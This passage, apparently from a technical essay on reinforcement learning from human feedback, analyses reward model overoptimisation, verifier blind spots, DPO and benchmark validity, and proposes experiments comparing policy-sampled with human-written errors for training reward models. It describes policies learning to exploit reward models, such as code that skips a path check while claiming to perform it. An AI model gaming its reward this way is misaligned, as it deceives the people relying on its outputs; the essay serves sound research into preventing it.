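Errors can also combine. Suppose 1% of a policy's answers to the /safedir task skip `realpath` and, independently, 1% contain a comment claiming that the function follows links. Only one answer in 10,000 does both. If the reward model slightly overrates each habit and training raises both to 50%, a quarter of the answers will skip the check while claiming to perform it. The early samples used to train the reward model may contain many examples of each habit but none of the combination.

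KL divergence is a poor guide to this danger when comparing the two methods. In the last row of the table, the policy after reinforcement learning is only 2.7 nats from its starting point, which is less than the limit for best-of-64, yet the error makes up 31% of its outputs, compared with 0.13% for best-of-64. Best-of-n spreads its changes over all high-scoring answers, whereas reinforcement learning can concentrate nearly all of its divergence on one. Similarly, one of the robot verifiers did little harm in best-of-10 but ruined the policy when its scores guided the movements directly.

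### How far optimisation can go

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the point at which more optimisation starts to do harm. A 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project supplied the gold reward by labelling pairs of answers written by the policy. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these pairs, then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each of the smaller models.

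Every negative came from the policy, and every label matched the gold reward. The gold reward still rose and then fell under both best-of-n and reinforcement learning. So sampling negatives from the policy doesn't prevent overoptimisation if the developer collects them only once.

Gao and colleagues found simple formulas for the gold reward. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they are

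`best-of-n: gold reward = d * (a - b * d)`

`reinforcement learning: gold reward = d * (a - b * log d)`

Here a measures how much optimisation helps at first, and b measures how quickly the reward model's mistakes reduce that benefit. Both constants depend on the reward model and the method. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. With a = 1 and b = 0.2, the peak is at 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 samples per prompt. Losing the whole gain would take 25 nats, or about 200 billion samples per prompt. No developer will draw that many samples, but reinforcement learning can pass 25 nats in an ordinary training run.

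The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the curve up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning is less certain. Its slope is infinite at the starting point, so it must be wrong there.

Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, and also more before that reward began to fall. When they compared the methods by the reward model's own score instead, the curves looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak. Reinforcement learning is therefore no worse as a way to use a reward model, but it makes going past the peak much easier. Adding a KL penalty made training settle earlier but didn't improve the gold reward at a given divergence, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their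 settings.

Later work has confirmed the basic pattern for best-of-n. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) cites a proof that the method overoptimises at large n when the reward model has a fixed amount of error. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026), three reward models each chose from up to 405 answers. The standard Bradley-Terry model scored its choices higher than the other two scored theirs, but a separate gold model scored the Bradley-Terry choices lowest.

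What Gao and colleagues couldn't describe neatly was the effect of the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose a rule for it. In their theory, the highest achievable gain from M comparisons and a KL budget of K is roughly proportional to

`square root of min(log M, K)`

A developer gains nothing by letting the policy move much further than log M, where M is the number of comparisons, because the comparisons don't contain enough information to guide it. Doubling this limit requires squaring the number of comparisons and increases the achievable gain by only about 41%.

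To test the rule, the researchers had a 70-billion-parameter reward model label up to 300,000 pairs of answers from one policy. They trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and measured the best gold reward each achieved with up to 8,192 samples per prompt. For the smallest model, the predicted curve explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for a curve proportional to the square root of M. But a curve proportional to log M explained 99.0%, so the evidence is much better for slow growth than for the exact formula.

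The researchers never trained a policy in these experiments. They imitated reinforcement learning by giving more weight to high-scoring answers from the original 8,192, so no new kind of error could appear. Their theory also assumes that someone chooses all the pairs in advance, so it doesn't cover how much a developer could gain by comparing fresh answers after each round, which helped in the earlier refresh experiments.

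### Random mistakes and blind spots

Not every error in a reward model does the same damage. Gao and colleagues consider a score that equals the gold reward plus independent random noise. If both follow a normal distribution, then selecting answers with higher scores raises the gold reward by only a fraction of the increase in score:

`fraction = variance of gold reward / (variance of gold reward + variance of noise)`

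If the noise and the gold reward have equal variances, half of every gain in score is real. This kind of noise wastes effort, but it never makes the gold reward fall. Since the gold reward did fall in the experiments, the reward models must have made other kinds of mistakes, such as consistently overrating certain answers.

Reinforcement learning can tolerate a surprising amount of random error in the reward. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B to solve short Python problems, using test results as the reward. For each problem, the policy wrote a group of programs, and training favoured those that scored above the group's average. With probability p, the researchers reversed all of the group's test results, so that training favoured the failing programs. They then evaluated the trained policy with correct tests.

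The policy averaged 89.0% without noise. It stayed within 1 percentage point of that at noise rates up to 20%, and within about 2 points at 30%. At 40% and above, its score dropped substantially. The comparison used only 90 test problems and a few runs per setting, and at 20% noise the 95% interval for the change in score runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. The title's claim is therefore somewhat stronger than the data support.

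Training still works because the reversed groups, which push the policy in exactly the wrong direction, are outnumbered. If a fraction p of the groups is reversed, the average training signal shrinks to 1 - 2p times its normal size. That is 60% at p = 0.2 and 40% at p = 0.3, and the signal still points in the right direction until it reaches zero at p = 0.5. Corrupting individual programs or tests at a rate of 10% appeared to do more harm than reversing whole groups, though most of those comparisons had only one or two runs.

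Plesner and colleagues drew new noise every time a problem came up, so no type of wrong program could reliably get a good score. They say this doesn't model a persistent blind spot, an error that the verifier accepts every time. An invented example shows how much the difference matters. Suppose a policy is right 10% of the time, and two verifiers each accept all its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. The first accepts wrong answers at random, while the second always accepts one particular error, which makes up a fifth of the wrong answers, and rejects the rest.

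| Verifier | Wrong answers accepted at the start | Right answers after training at β = 0.1 | Average reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random mistakes | 20% | 99.7% | 0.998 |
| One blind spot | 20% | 36% | 1.000 |

If a verifier's mistakes are random, a wrong answer gets an average reward of 0.2 and a right one gets 1, so training removes almost all the wrong answers. If the verifier has a blind spot, one particular error gets the same reward as a right answer. That error remains 1.8 times as common as right answers, as it was before training, while the average reward looks perfect. Measuring error rates on the starting policy can't tell these two verifiers apart.

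Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with language models that predicted whether each program would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy reached 87.1%. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 70.4% and then declined, although the judge's scores kept rising. This looks like overoptimisation, but it comes from a single run, and the judge's scores were for training problems, while the correct tests were run on different problems. Both judges recognised over 90% of the correct results, but the smaller one was wrong more often when it predicted a pass, and a policy can exploit that kind of error.

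Random mistakes can also enter a reward model's training labels. When Aouad and colleagues sampled labels with probabilities based on the gold scores, 33.6% differed from the noiseless labels, and the gold reward still grew with more data in much the same way. More labels can average out such noise, whoever wrote the answers, but they can't teach the model to catch an error it consistently misses unless some of the negatives contain that error and are labeled correctly.

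### When there is no separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy on pairs of answers without first training a reward model. It takes the formula for the optimal policy and solves it for the reward. An answer's score is then β times the log of how much more likely the new policy p is to write it than the starting policy p0, plus a constant for each prompt. The constant cancels when this score goes into the usual pairwise loss:

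`loss = -log sigmoid(β * [log(p(y+)/p0(y+)) - log(p(y-)/p0(y-))])`

In a reward model, a negative changes only how answers are scored. In DPO, it also acts directly on the policy, since one way to reduce the loss is to make the negative less likely. The preferred answer may become less likely too. Suppose the starting policy writes each of two answers 10% of the time, and training reduces the preferred answer to 5% and the negative to 1%. The loss falls because the preferred answer is now five times as likely as the negative, but 14% of the policy's outputs have shifted to answers outside the pair. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) describes this drift towards unseen answers as a common problem when the training data cover few of the possible answers.

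DPO is a doubtful test of whether human-written negatives are useful for training reward models. If the policy would almost never make a particular mistake, making it even rarer does little by itself, but a reward model could still learn from that mistake to recognise similar ones. Pairs that improve a policy under DPO also may not necessarily teach a reward model to judge that policy's later errors.

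DPO has its own form of overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the formula Gao and colleagues proposed for reinforcement learning also fits the win rates of policies trained with DPO and similar methods. A formula with the same shape as their best-of-n curve fits about equally well, so the fit is only weak evidence about the mechanism.

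*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known argument for using the policy's own answers in this kind of training. The paper compares methods on simple artificial problems and on language models. Methods that sampled new answers from the policy, or that pushed down the probability of bad answers, generally beat methods that only imitated good answers from a fixed dataset. Sampling helped most when the starting policy rarely wrote the best answers. When the policy already wrote them often, a fixed dataset could be enough.

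Tajwar and colleagues use "on-policy data" to mean the answers that the policy learns from. In the reinforcement learning methods they tested, a reward model trained on a fixed set of preferences scored those answers. Their results support sampling from the policy while training it, but do not show which negatives the reward model should have learned from.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* compares ordinary DPO with an online version that uses the same loss and the same human preferences. In the online version, a reward model trained on those preferences ranked 25 new summaries from the policy for each prompt, and the best and worst became a new training pair. With GPT-4o as the judge, online DPO policies with 1.4 billion parameters beat human-written summaries 56.1% of the time, compared with 49.7% for ordinary DPO. At 2.8 billion parameters, the figures were 60.8% and 54.9%. The reward model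 received no labels for the new summaries, yet it ranked them well enough to improve the policy. This is evidence against a strict rule that a reward model must train on the current policy's errors, at least when the policy hasn't changed much.

Even for DPO, the policy's own answers aren't always best. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, trained three policies either on pairs from an existing dataset or on pairs the policy had just written. The same model labelled both kinds. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 after one round.

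| Policy | Before training | Existing pairs | Policy's own pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, 8B | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% |
| Zephyr, 7B | 8.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% |
| Phi-2, 2.7B | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% |

For Zephyr, the better source of pairs changed in the second round. After a first round on existing pairs, a second round on its own pairs raised its win rate to 33.3%, compared with 23.8% for more of the existing pairs. Sun and colleagues suggest that a policy first needs varied answers to learn what people prefer, and then benefits from high-quality answers close to its own. A simpler explanation for much of this may be that when a weak policy writes both answers, the preferred one is probably also poor, so the pair offers little worth imitating. As in the refresh experiments, changing the source of the negatives also changed the positives.

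The preferred answers may not need to be good either. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) describes using DPO to train Tülu 3, an 8-billion-parameter policy, on pairs of answers from weaker models. With preferred answers from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the policy did about as well as with Tülu's original preference data, which relied on much stronger models (it scored 0.4 points higher on average). Preferred answers from a small Llama model raised the policy's accuracy on GSM8K by 5.5 points, even though that model was worse at GSM8K than the policy. The paper's explanation is that the policy learns from the difference in quality between the two answers. If that is right, DPO can use another model's errors to improve a policy, even if the policy doesn't make those errors itself.

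The image-caption study by Li and colleagues allows the most direct comparison between the two uses, because they tried policy-sampled pairs both for training a reward model and for DPO. Before DPO, 44.6% of the policy's captions mentioned an object that wasn't in the picture. One round of DPO on the policy's own captions reduced this to 39.0% when a reward model picked the pairs, 41.4% when the automatic check labelled them, and 41.2% when the pairs were random. Random pairs contain no reliable information about which caption is more accurate, so most of the improvement with checked pairs probably came from something other than the labels, perhaps a general change in how the policy writes captions. The researchers conclude that the labels added little. Pairs labelled by the same kind of check had produced their best reward model for choosing captions, but in DPO they worked no better than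 random pairs.

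## What experiment would justify one source over the other?

To settle the question, researchers would have to train two otherwise identical reward models, one on the policy's errors and one on errors written by people, then measure how much each improves the policy. None of the studies discussed so far made this comparison. It looks feasible for short programming tasks like the /safedir one, where hidden tests can supply the gold reward.

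### Five sources on the same prompts

The experiment would use a policy of about 8 billion parameters and a large set of Python tasks with thorough tests. The policy would answer each task several times, and the experimenters would keep 5,000 tasks that it sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. Each source would then contribute one pair of answers per task. All the pairs for a task would share the same right answer, written by the policy, and differ only in the wrong answer.

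| Source | Wrong answer |
|---|---|
| Policy-sampled | One of the policy's own failures on the task |
| Other-model | A failure by a different model of similar ability |
| Inserted | A programmer adds a bug to one of the policy's right answers |
| From scratch | A programmer writes the whole wrong answer |
| Mixture | Policy-sampled for half the tasks, inserted for the other half |

The mixture has 5,000 pairs like the others, so it can't win just by being larger.

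Every right answer must pass all the tests and every wrong one must fail at least one, so that the labels are equally reliable for both sources. If programmers have to write bugs that an existing critic sometimes misses, as CriticGPT's contractors did, the sampled failures must also be ones that the critic sometimes misses. Otherwise the experiment compares hard negatives with ordinary ones. Programmers should also insert each bug into a right answer other than the one it will be paired with, because a program and its altered copy are unusually easy to compare. The answers within each pair should match in length, since length can still be a clue to which one is right even when the averages are equal.

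Because the policy wrote all the right answers, a reward model trained on errors people wrote from scratch could learn to recognize who wrote an answer instead of whether it is right. An automatic formatter that also strips comments would remove some of the difference in style. To test how much the remaining difference matters, a sixth set of pairs would match the programmers' wrong answers with right answers written by the same programmers. If a reward model trained on these pairs does much better than the original one, the original was probably held back by learning to recognize the source.

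A single policy might make unusual errors, so the experiment should include a second policy. The errors sampled from each policy can then also serve as other-model negatives for the other, without extra sampling.

Researchers need to compare the two sources twice, once with equal numbers of pairs and once with equal hours of labor. The first comparison measures how much each example improves the reward model, and the second accounts for the labor a developer has to pay for. At the reviewing and writing times assumed earlier, 2,000 hours yield 3,000 written errors but only 600 policy failures if the policy is wrong 5% of the time. The policy's errors could therefore be more useful per pair and still produce a worse reward model for the same hours of labor. Tests can supply the labels in both comparisons, but the equal-hours comparison should count, for each sampled failure, the time reviewers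 would need to reach, say, 95% agreement with the tests. Otherwise, the result would apply only to tasks that already have tests.

### Three outcomes

The researchers first measure how well each reward model detects new policy errors. The policy answers new tasks, tests identify its failures, and people sort the failures by type without knowing the reward models' scores. The researchers set each reward model's cut-off so that it accepts 90% of right answers, then compare how many errors of each type the models reject. Estimating a rejection rate near 50% to within 5 percentage points takes about 380 examples of that error type. If the type makes up 6% of failures, the researchers need to collect about 6,400 failures.

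For best-of-n, each reward model chooses from the same samples, with n set to 4, 16 and 64. The tests determine the gold reward of each choice. The difference in gold reward between a random choice and a perfect choice shows how much room there was for improvement.

For reinforcement learning, the researchers train a copy of the policy against each reward model, save it at intervals and compare gold rewards at the same KL divergences, such as 10, 30 and 100 nats. Using the same KL penalty coefficient β for every run wouldn't be enough, because doubling all of a reward model's scores has the same effect as halving β, so two reward models that rank answers identically can move the policy by different amounts. The researchers should choose the KL values in advance, because comparing each run at its best point would hide overoptimisation that a developer without the gold reward couldn't have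 avoided.

A best-of-n test can't replace a reinforcement learning run. In the study by Shum and colleagues, the two verifiers that behaved so differently in reinforcement learning had improved best-of-n selection by 4.7 and 4.5 points, but their AUCs differed by 0.095, and the better one had about a third of the other's calibration error. AUC matters because reinforcement learning uses the scores of all the sampled answers. Shum and colleagues point out that, among pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the share in which the wrong answer gets more reward is 1 minus the AUC, or one pair in five at an AUC of 0.8.

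After reinforcement learning, the researchers should repeat the detection test on the trained policies' answers, which contain the errors that matter in the regret bound. They should also have every reward model score every trained policy. If an error is common in one policy and only that policy's reward model overrates it, that model's training data is probably the cause. If all the reward models overrate an error, they probably share a weakness.

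### Why benchmark accuracy isn't enough

Scoring the five reward models on a public benchmark would be far cheaper. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark of 1,865 prompts, most with one good answer and three worse ones, and measured how well its scores predict a reward model's usefulness. The scores predicted usefulness well for best-of-n. The researchers had 113 reward models choose from 16 answers by Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the average quality of the chosen answers on seven other tests.

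The results were different with reinforcement learning, where Malik and colleagues trained the same policy against 17 reward models using PPO (proximal policy optimisation). The policy started with an average of 54.1 on nine tests. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 raised it to similar averages, close to the 60.3 of a version trained with DPO. The benchmark roughly indicated the result only for low-scoring reward models.

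Some of the reward models with the highest benchmark scores barely helped. They had started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, while the policy came from the same base model, Llama 3.1 8B, but had different later training. Performance also dropped when the reward model and PPO used prompts from different collections. Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using the finished model. Switching benchmarks wouldn't solve the problem, because scores on the five evaluations they compared were highly correlated (0.89 to 0.98).

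These results support starting all the reward models from the policy's own weights and using the same prompts. Otherwise, the effect of mismatched lineage could be mistaken for an effect of the negatives. The results also show how a reinforcement learning test can miss real differences. Malik and colleagues reported the best saved version of each policy, which may partly explain why so many reward models appeared equally good.

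Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, used each of nine leading reward models to choose training pairs for the same Llama 3.1 8B Instruct policy. After DPO, they put the nine policies on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models, and collected 12,190 votes. The reward models' accuracy on earlier votes from the site best predicted how the policies ranked. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the ranking. Four policies scored slightly below the starting policy, although the differences were within the margin of error.

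The headline correlation of 0.77 between the researchers' own benchmark and the final ranking is uncertain, because it comes from only nine reward models and the researchers had compared many possible predictors. With so few models, the true value could plausibly lie anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95. The training also resembled best-of-n more than reinforcement learning, since the preferred answer in each pair was the one the reward model scored highest among 16 samples from the starting policy.

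Frick and colleagues found that a reward model's results on its weakest categories usually predicted the ranking better than its average did. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area, which is a good reason for this experiment to report detection by error type. They also criticise benchmarks that create wrong answers by altering good ones, because such errors may not look like those a reward model has to judge in training. To test correctness, they sampled 32 answers per prompt from the same model and labelled them with automatic checks, a method similar to the detection test proposed here.

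Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the gaps between scores. Malik and colleagues cite *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) for the finding that RLHF results depend on both a reward model's accuracy and the variance of its scores across the policy's answers to a prompt. The formula for the optimal policy shows one reason. Suppose a policy is right 60% of the time and two reward models both rank every right answer above every wrong one, so both would get a perfect score on a benchmark. The first separates right answers from wrong ones by 2 points and the second by 0.02. At β = 0.2, the optimal policy is right almost 100% of the time under the first reward model, but only 62% of the time under the second.

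Multiplying all the scores by 100 would fix that example, but no single multiplier works if the gaps are wide on some prompts and tiny on others. The researchers should therefore record the variance of each reward model's scores on the policy's own answers.

### Testing whether two sources are comparable

Failing to find a difference does not show that human-written negatives are "comparable" to the policy's own errors. Suppose two reward models choose answers to 200 tasks. One succeeds on 16 tasks where the other fails, and the reverse happens on 10. The difference is 3 points, with a 95% interval from -2 to 8, which is compatible with no difference and also with a large one.

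Before researchers see the results of an equivalence test, they have to state a margin, the largest difference they would consider unimportant. They conclude that the two sources are equivalent only if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin, which amounts to two one-sided tests at the 5% level.

How strict a 3-point margin is depends on how much a reward model helps. In Shum and colleagues' experiments, a verifier trained on the policy's own attempts raised Qwen3-Coder-Flash's success rate by 7 points and Qwen3-Coder-Max's by 4. A rival verifier could lose 43% of the first gain or three quarters of the second and still be within 3 points.

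The number of prompts depends mostly on how often the two results disagree. Suppose they disagree on 13% of prompts: one reward model leads to success on 8% where the other fails, and the reverse happens on 5%. Score each prompt 1, -1 or 0 accordingly. The average is the 3-point difference, and the variance is about 0.13. An 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level then requires

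`n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 * 0.13 / 0.03^2 = about 1,130`

To establish equivalence within 3 points when the sources really are equal, both one-sided tests must succeed. Each needs a 90% chance of success for the pair to have an 80% chance, which gives

`n = (1.645 + 1.28)^2 * 0.13 / 0.03^2 = about 1,240`

Other questions can take many more prompts, or somewhat fewer. The table assumes the same 13% disagreement and 80% power.

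| What the researchers want to show | Prompts needed |
|---|---|
| A 3-point difference | 1,130 |
| Equivalence within 3 points, if there is no true difference | 1,240 |
| Equivalence within 3 points, if the true difference is 1 point | 2,010 |
| Equivalence within 1 point, if there is no true difference | 11,100 |
| Human-written errors are less than 3 points worse, if there is no true difference | 890 |

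Using the same prompts for every reward model greatly reduces the number of prompts needed. With separate prompts and success rates around 60%, detecting a 3-point difference would take about 4,100 prompts for each source.

Shum and colleagues used 500 tasks, which is too few for either conclusion. The policy's own attempts led Claude's by 0.4 points. If the choices disagreed on 13% of tasks, the 90% interval for that lead would run from -2.3 to 3.1 points, with its upper end just outside a 3-point margin.

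Five sources also allow ten pairwise comparisons, and one of them could easily look significant by chance. Correcting for all ten would raise the number of prompts needed from 1,130 to about 1,920. Researchers can avoid this increase by naming one main comparison in advance, such as policy-sampled against inserted errors after reinforcement learning, and treating the rest as exploratory.

An insensitive experiment can make any two sources look equivalent. To check for this, the researchers should include a reward model deliberately made worse by reversing some of its training labels. Malik and colleagues used reversed preferences to produce weak reward models. If a policy trained against the damaged reward model does as well as the others, a lack of difference between the remaining sources is very weak evidence that they are equally good.

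### Several training runs per source

Testing on more prompts can't correct for randomness in training. Reward models trained on the same pairs in a different order will differ, and reinforcement learning adds more randomness. If only one reward model is trained per source, testing on even 100,000 prompts would only show very precisely how those particular models differ.

Suppose the standard deviation between runs is 1.5 points. Even if the two sources were equally good and the number of prompts unlimited, one run from each source would differ by 3 points or more about one time in six. Detecting a true 3-point difference with 80% power would take roughly 1,900 prompts with ten runs per source, or more than 5,000 with five. These prompt counts rest on the cautious assumption that extra runs don't reduce the uncertainty from the choice of prompts.

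The variation between training runs is hard to guess. When Li and colleagues trained linear layers with eight seeds, scores on one benchmark category varied by about 0.7 points for a 2-billion-parameter network and 1.3 points for an 8-billion-parameter one. Results could vary considerably more when every weight in the reward model is trained and reinforcement learning follows. Li and colleagues used only one seed for their best-of-n results, so their intervals account for the choice of prompts but not for variation between training runs.

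Ten runs for each of five sources means 50 reinforcement learning runs per policy, not counting the equal-cost comparison. If that is too many, dropping a source would weaken the experiment less than dropping most of the repeat runs.

### What each result would support

The full experiment could also include a second round. The developer would sample new failures from the trained policy, and the programmers would read some of the policy's answers before writing new errors. This would test human-written errors at their best, since the programmers could respond to what the policy has learned.

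| Pattern of results | Position it would support |
|---|---|
| Policy-sampled errors win after reinforcement learning, at equal numbers and at equal cost | Developers should train on the policy's own errors |
| Policy-sampled errors win at equal numbers, but human-written errors win at equal cost | Sampled errors teach more per example. Developers should sample where labels are cheap and consider written errors elsewhere |
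| Inserted errors stay within the margin for both best-of-n and reinforcement learning | Human-written errors are comparable, so cost can decide |
| Inserted errors stay within the margin for best-of-n but lose after reinforcement learning | Human-written errors are good enough for selecting answers but not for training the policy |
| Policy-sampled and other-model errors are equivalent, and both beat human-written errors | The errors should come from a model, but it needn't be the current policy |
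| The mixture beats both policy-sampled and inserted errors at the same size | The two sources teach different things, and developers should combine them |
| Errors from scratch lose, but do well when paired with people's right answers | The source shortcut did the damage, more than the errors themselves |
| Human-written errors lose in the first round but catch up in the second | People can write useful errors once they have seen the policy's latest answers |
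| The interval includes both zero and differences larger than the margin | Neither position. The experiment needs more prompts or more runs |

Reward models may also detect different errors even though the policies trained against them get the same gold reward. The errors that one model misses may be too rare to matter, or the policy may not have had enough training to exploit them. Comparing gold rewards at higher KL divergences would help distinguish these explanations.

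### A pilot for a small team

A small team could begin by comparing policy-sampled errors, inserted errors and an equal mixture of the two. It would need 400 training tasks and about 1,240 test tasks from public collections of Python problems that come with tests. At 40 minutes each, writing 400 inserted errors would take about 270 hours, though short functions may take less time. The pilot should use best-of-16 and leave out reinforcement learning at first. Sampling 16 answers to each test task would produce about 20,000 programs, which the supplied tests can label automatically.

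Training the reward models can also take little computing. A linear layer on a frozen network, like those of Li and colleagues, needs about a thousandth of the computing required to train the whole network. Once the network has processed the answers, the team can train dozens of these layers with different seeds and data orders. However, a linear layer may favour errors that the frozen network already represents clearly, so the team should repeat the comparison with a few fully trainable reward models. It should also train on 100 and 200 pairs to see whether the gap between sources narrows as the data grow.

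A difference of 5 points or more that holds across seeds would be a good reason to pay for the reinforcement learning experiment. If the difference is smaller, the pilot would still help the team plan that experiment, because it measures how often the reward models disagree and how much results vary between runs, which so far are only guesses. For example, if the models disagree on 20% of prompts instead of 13%, detecting a 3-point difference takes about 1,740 prompts instead of 1,130.
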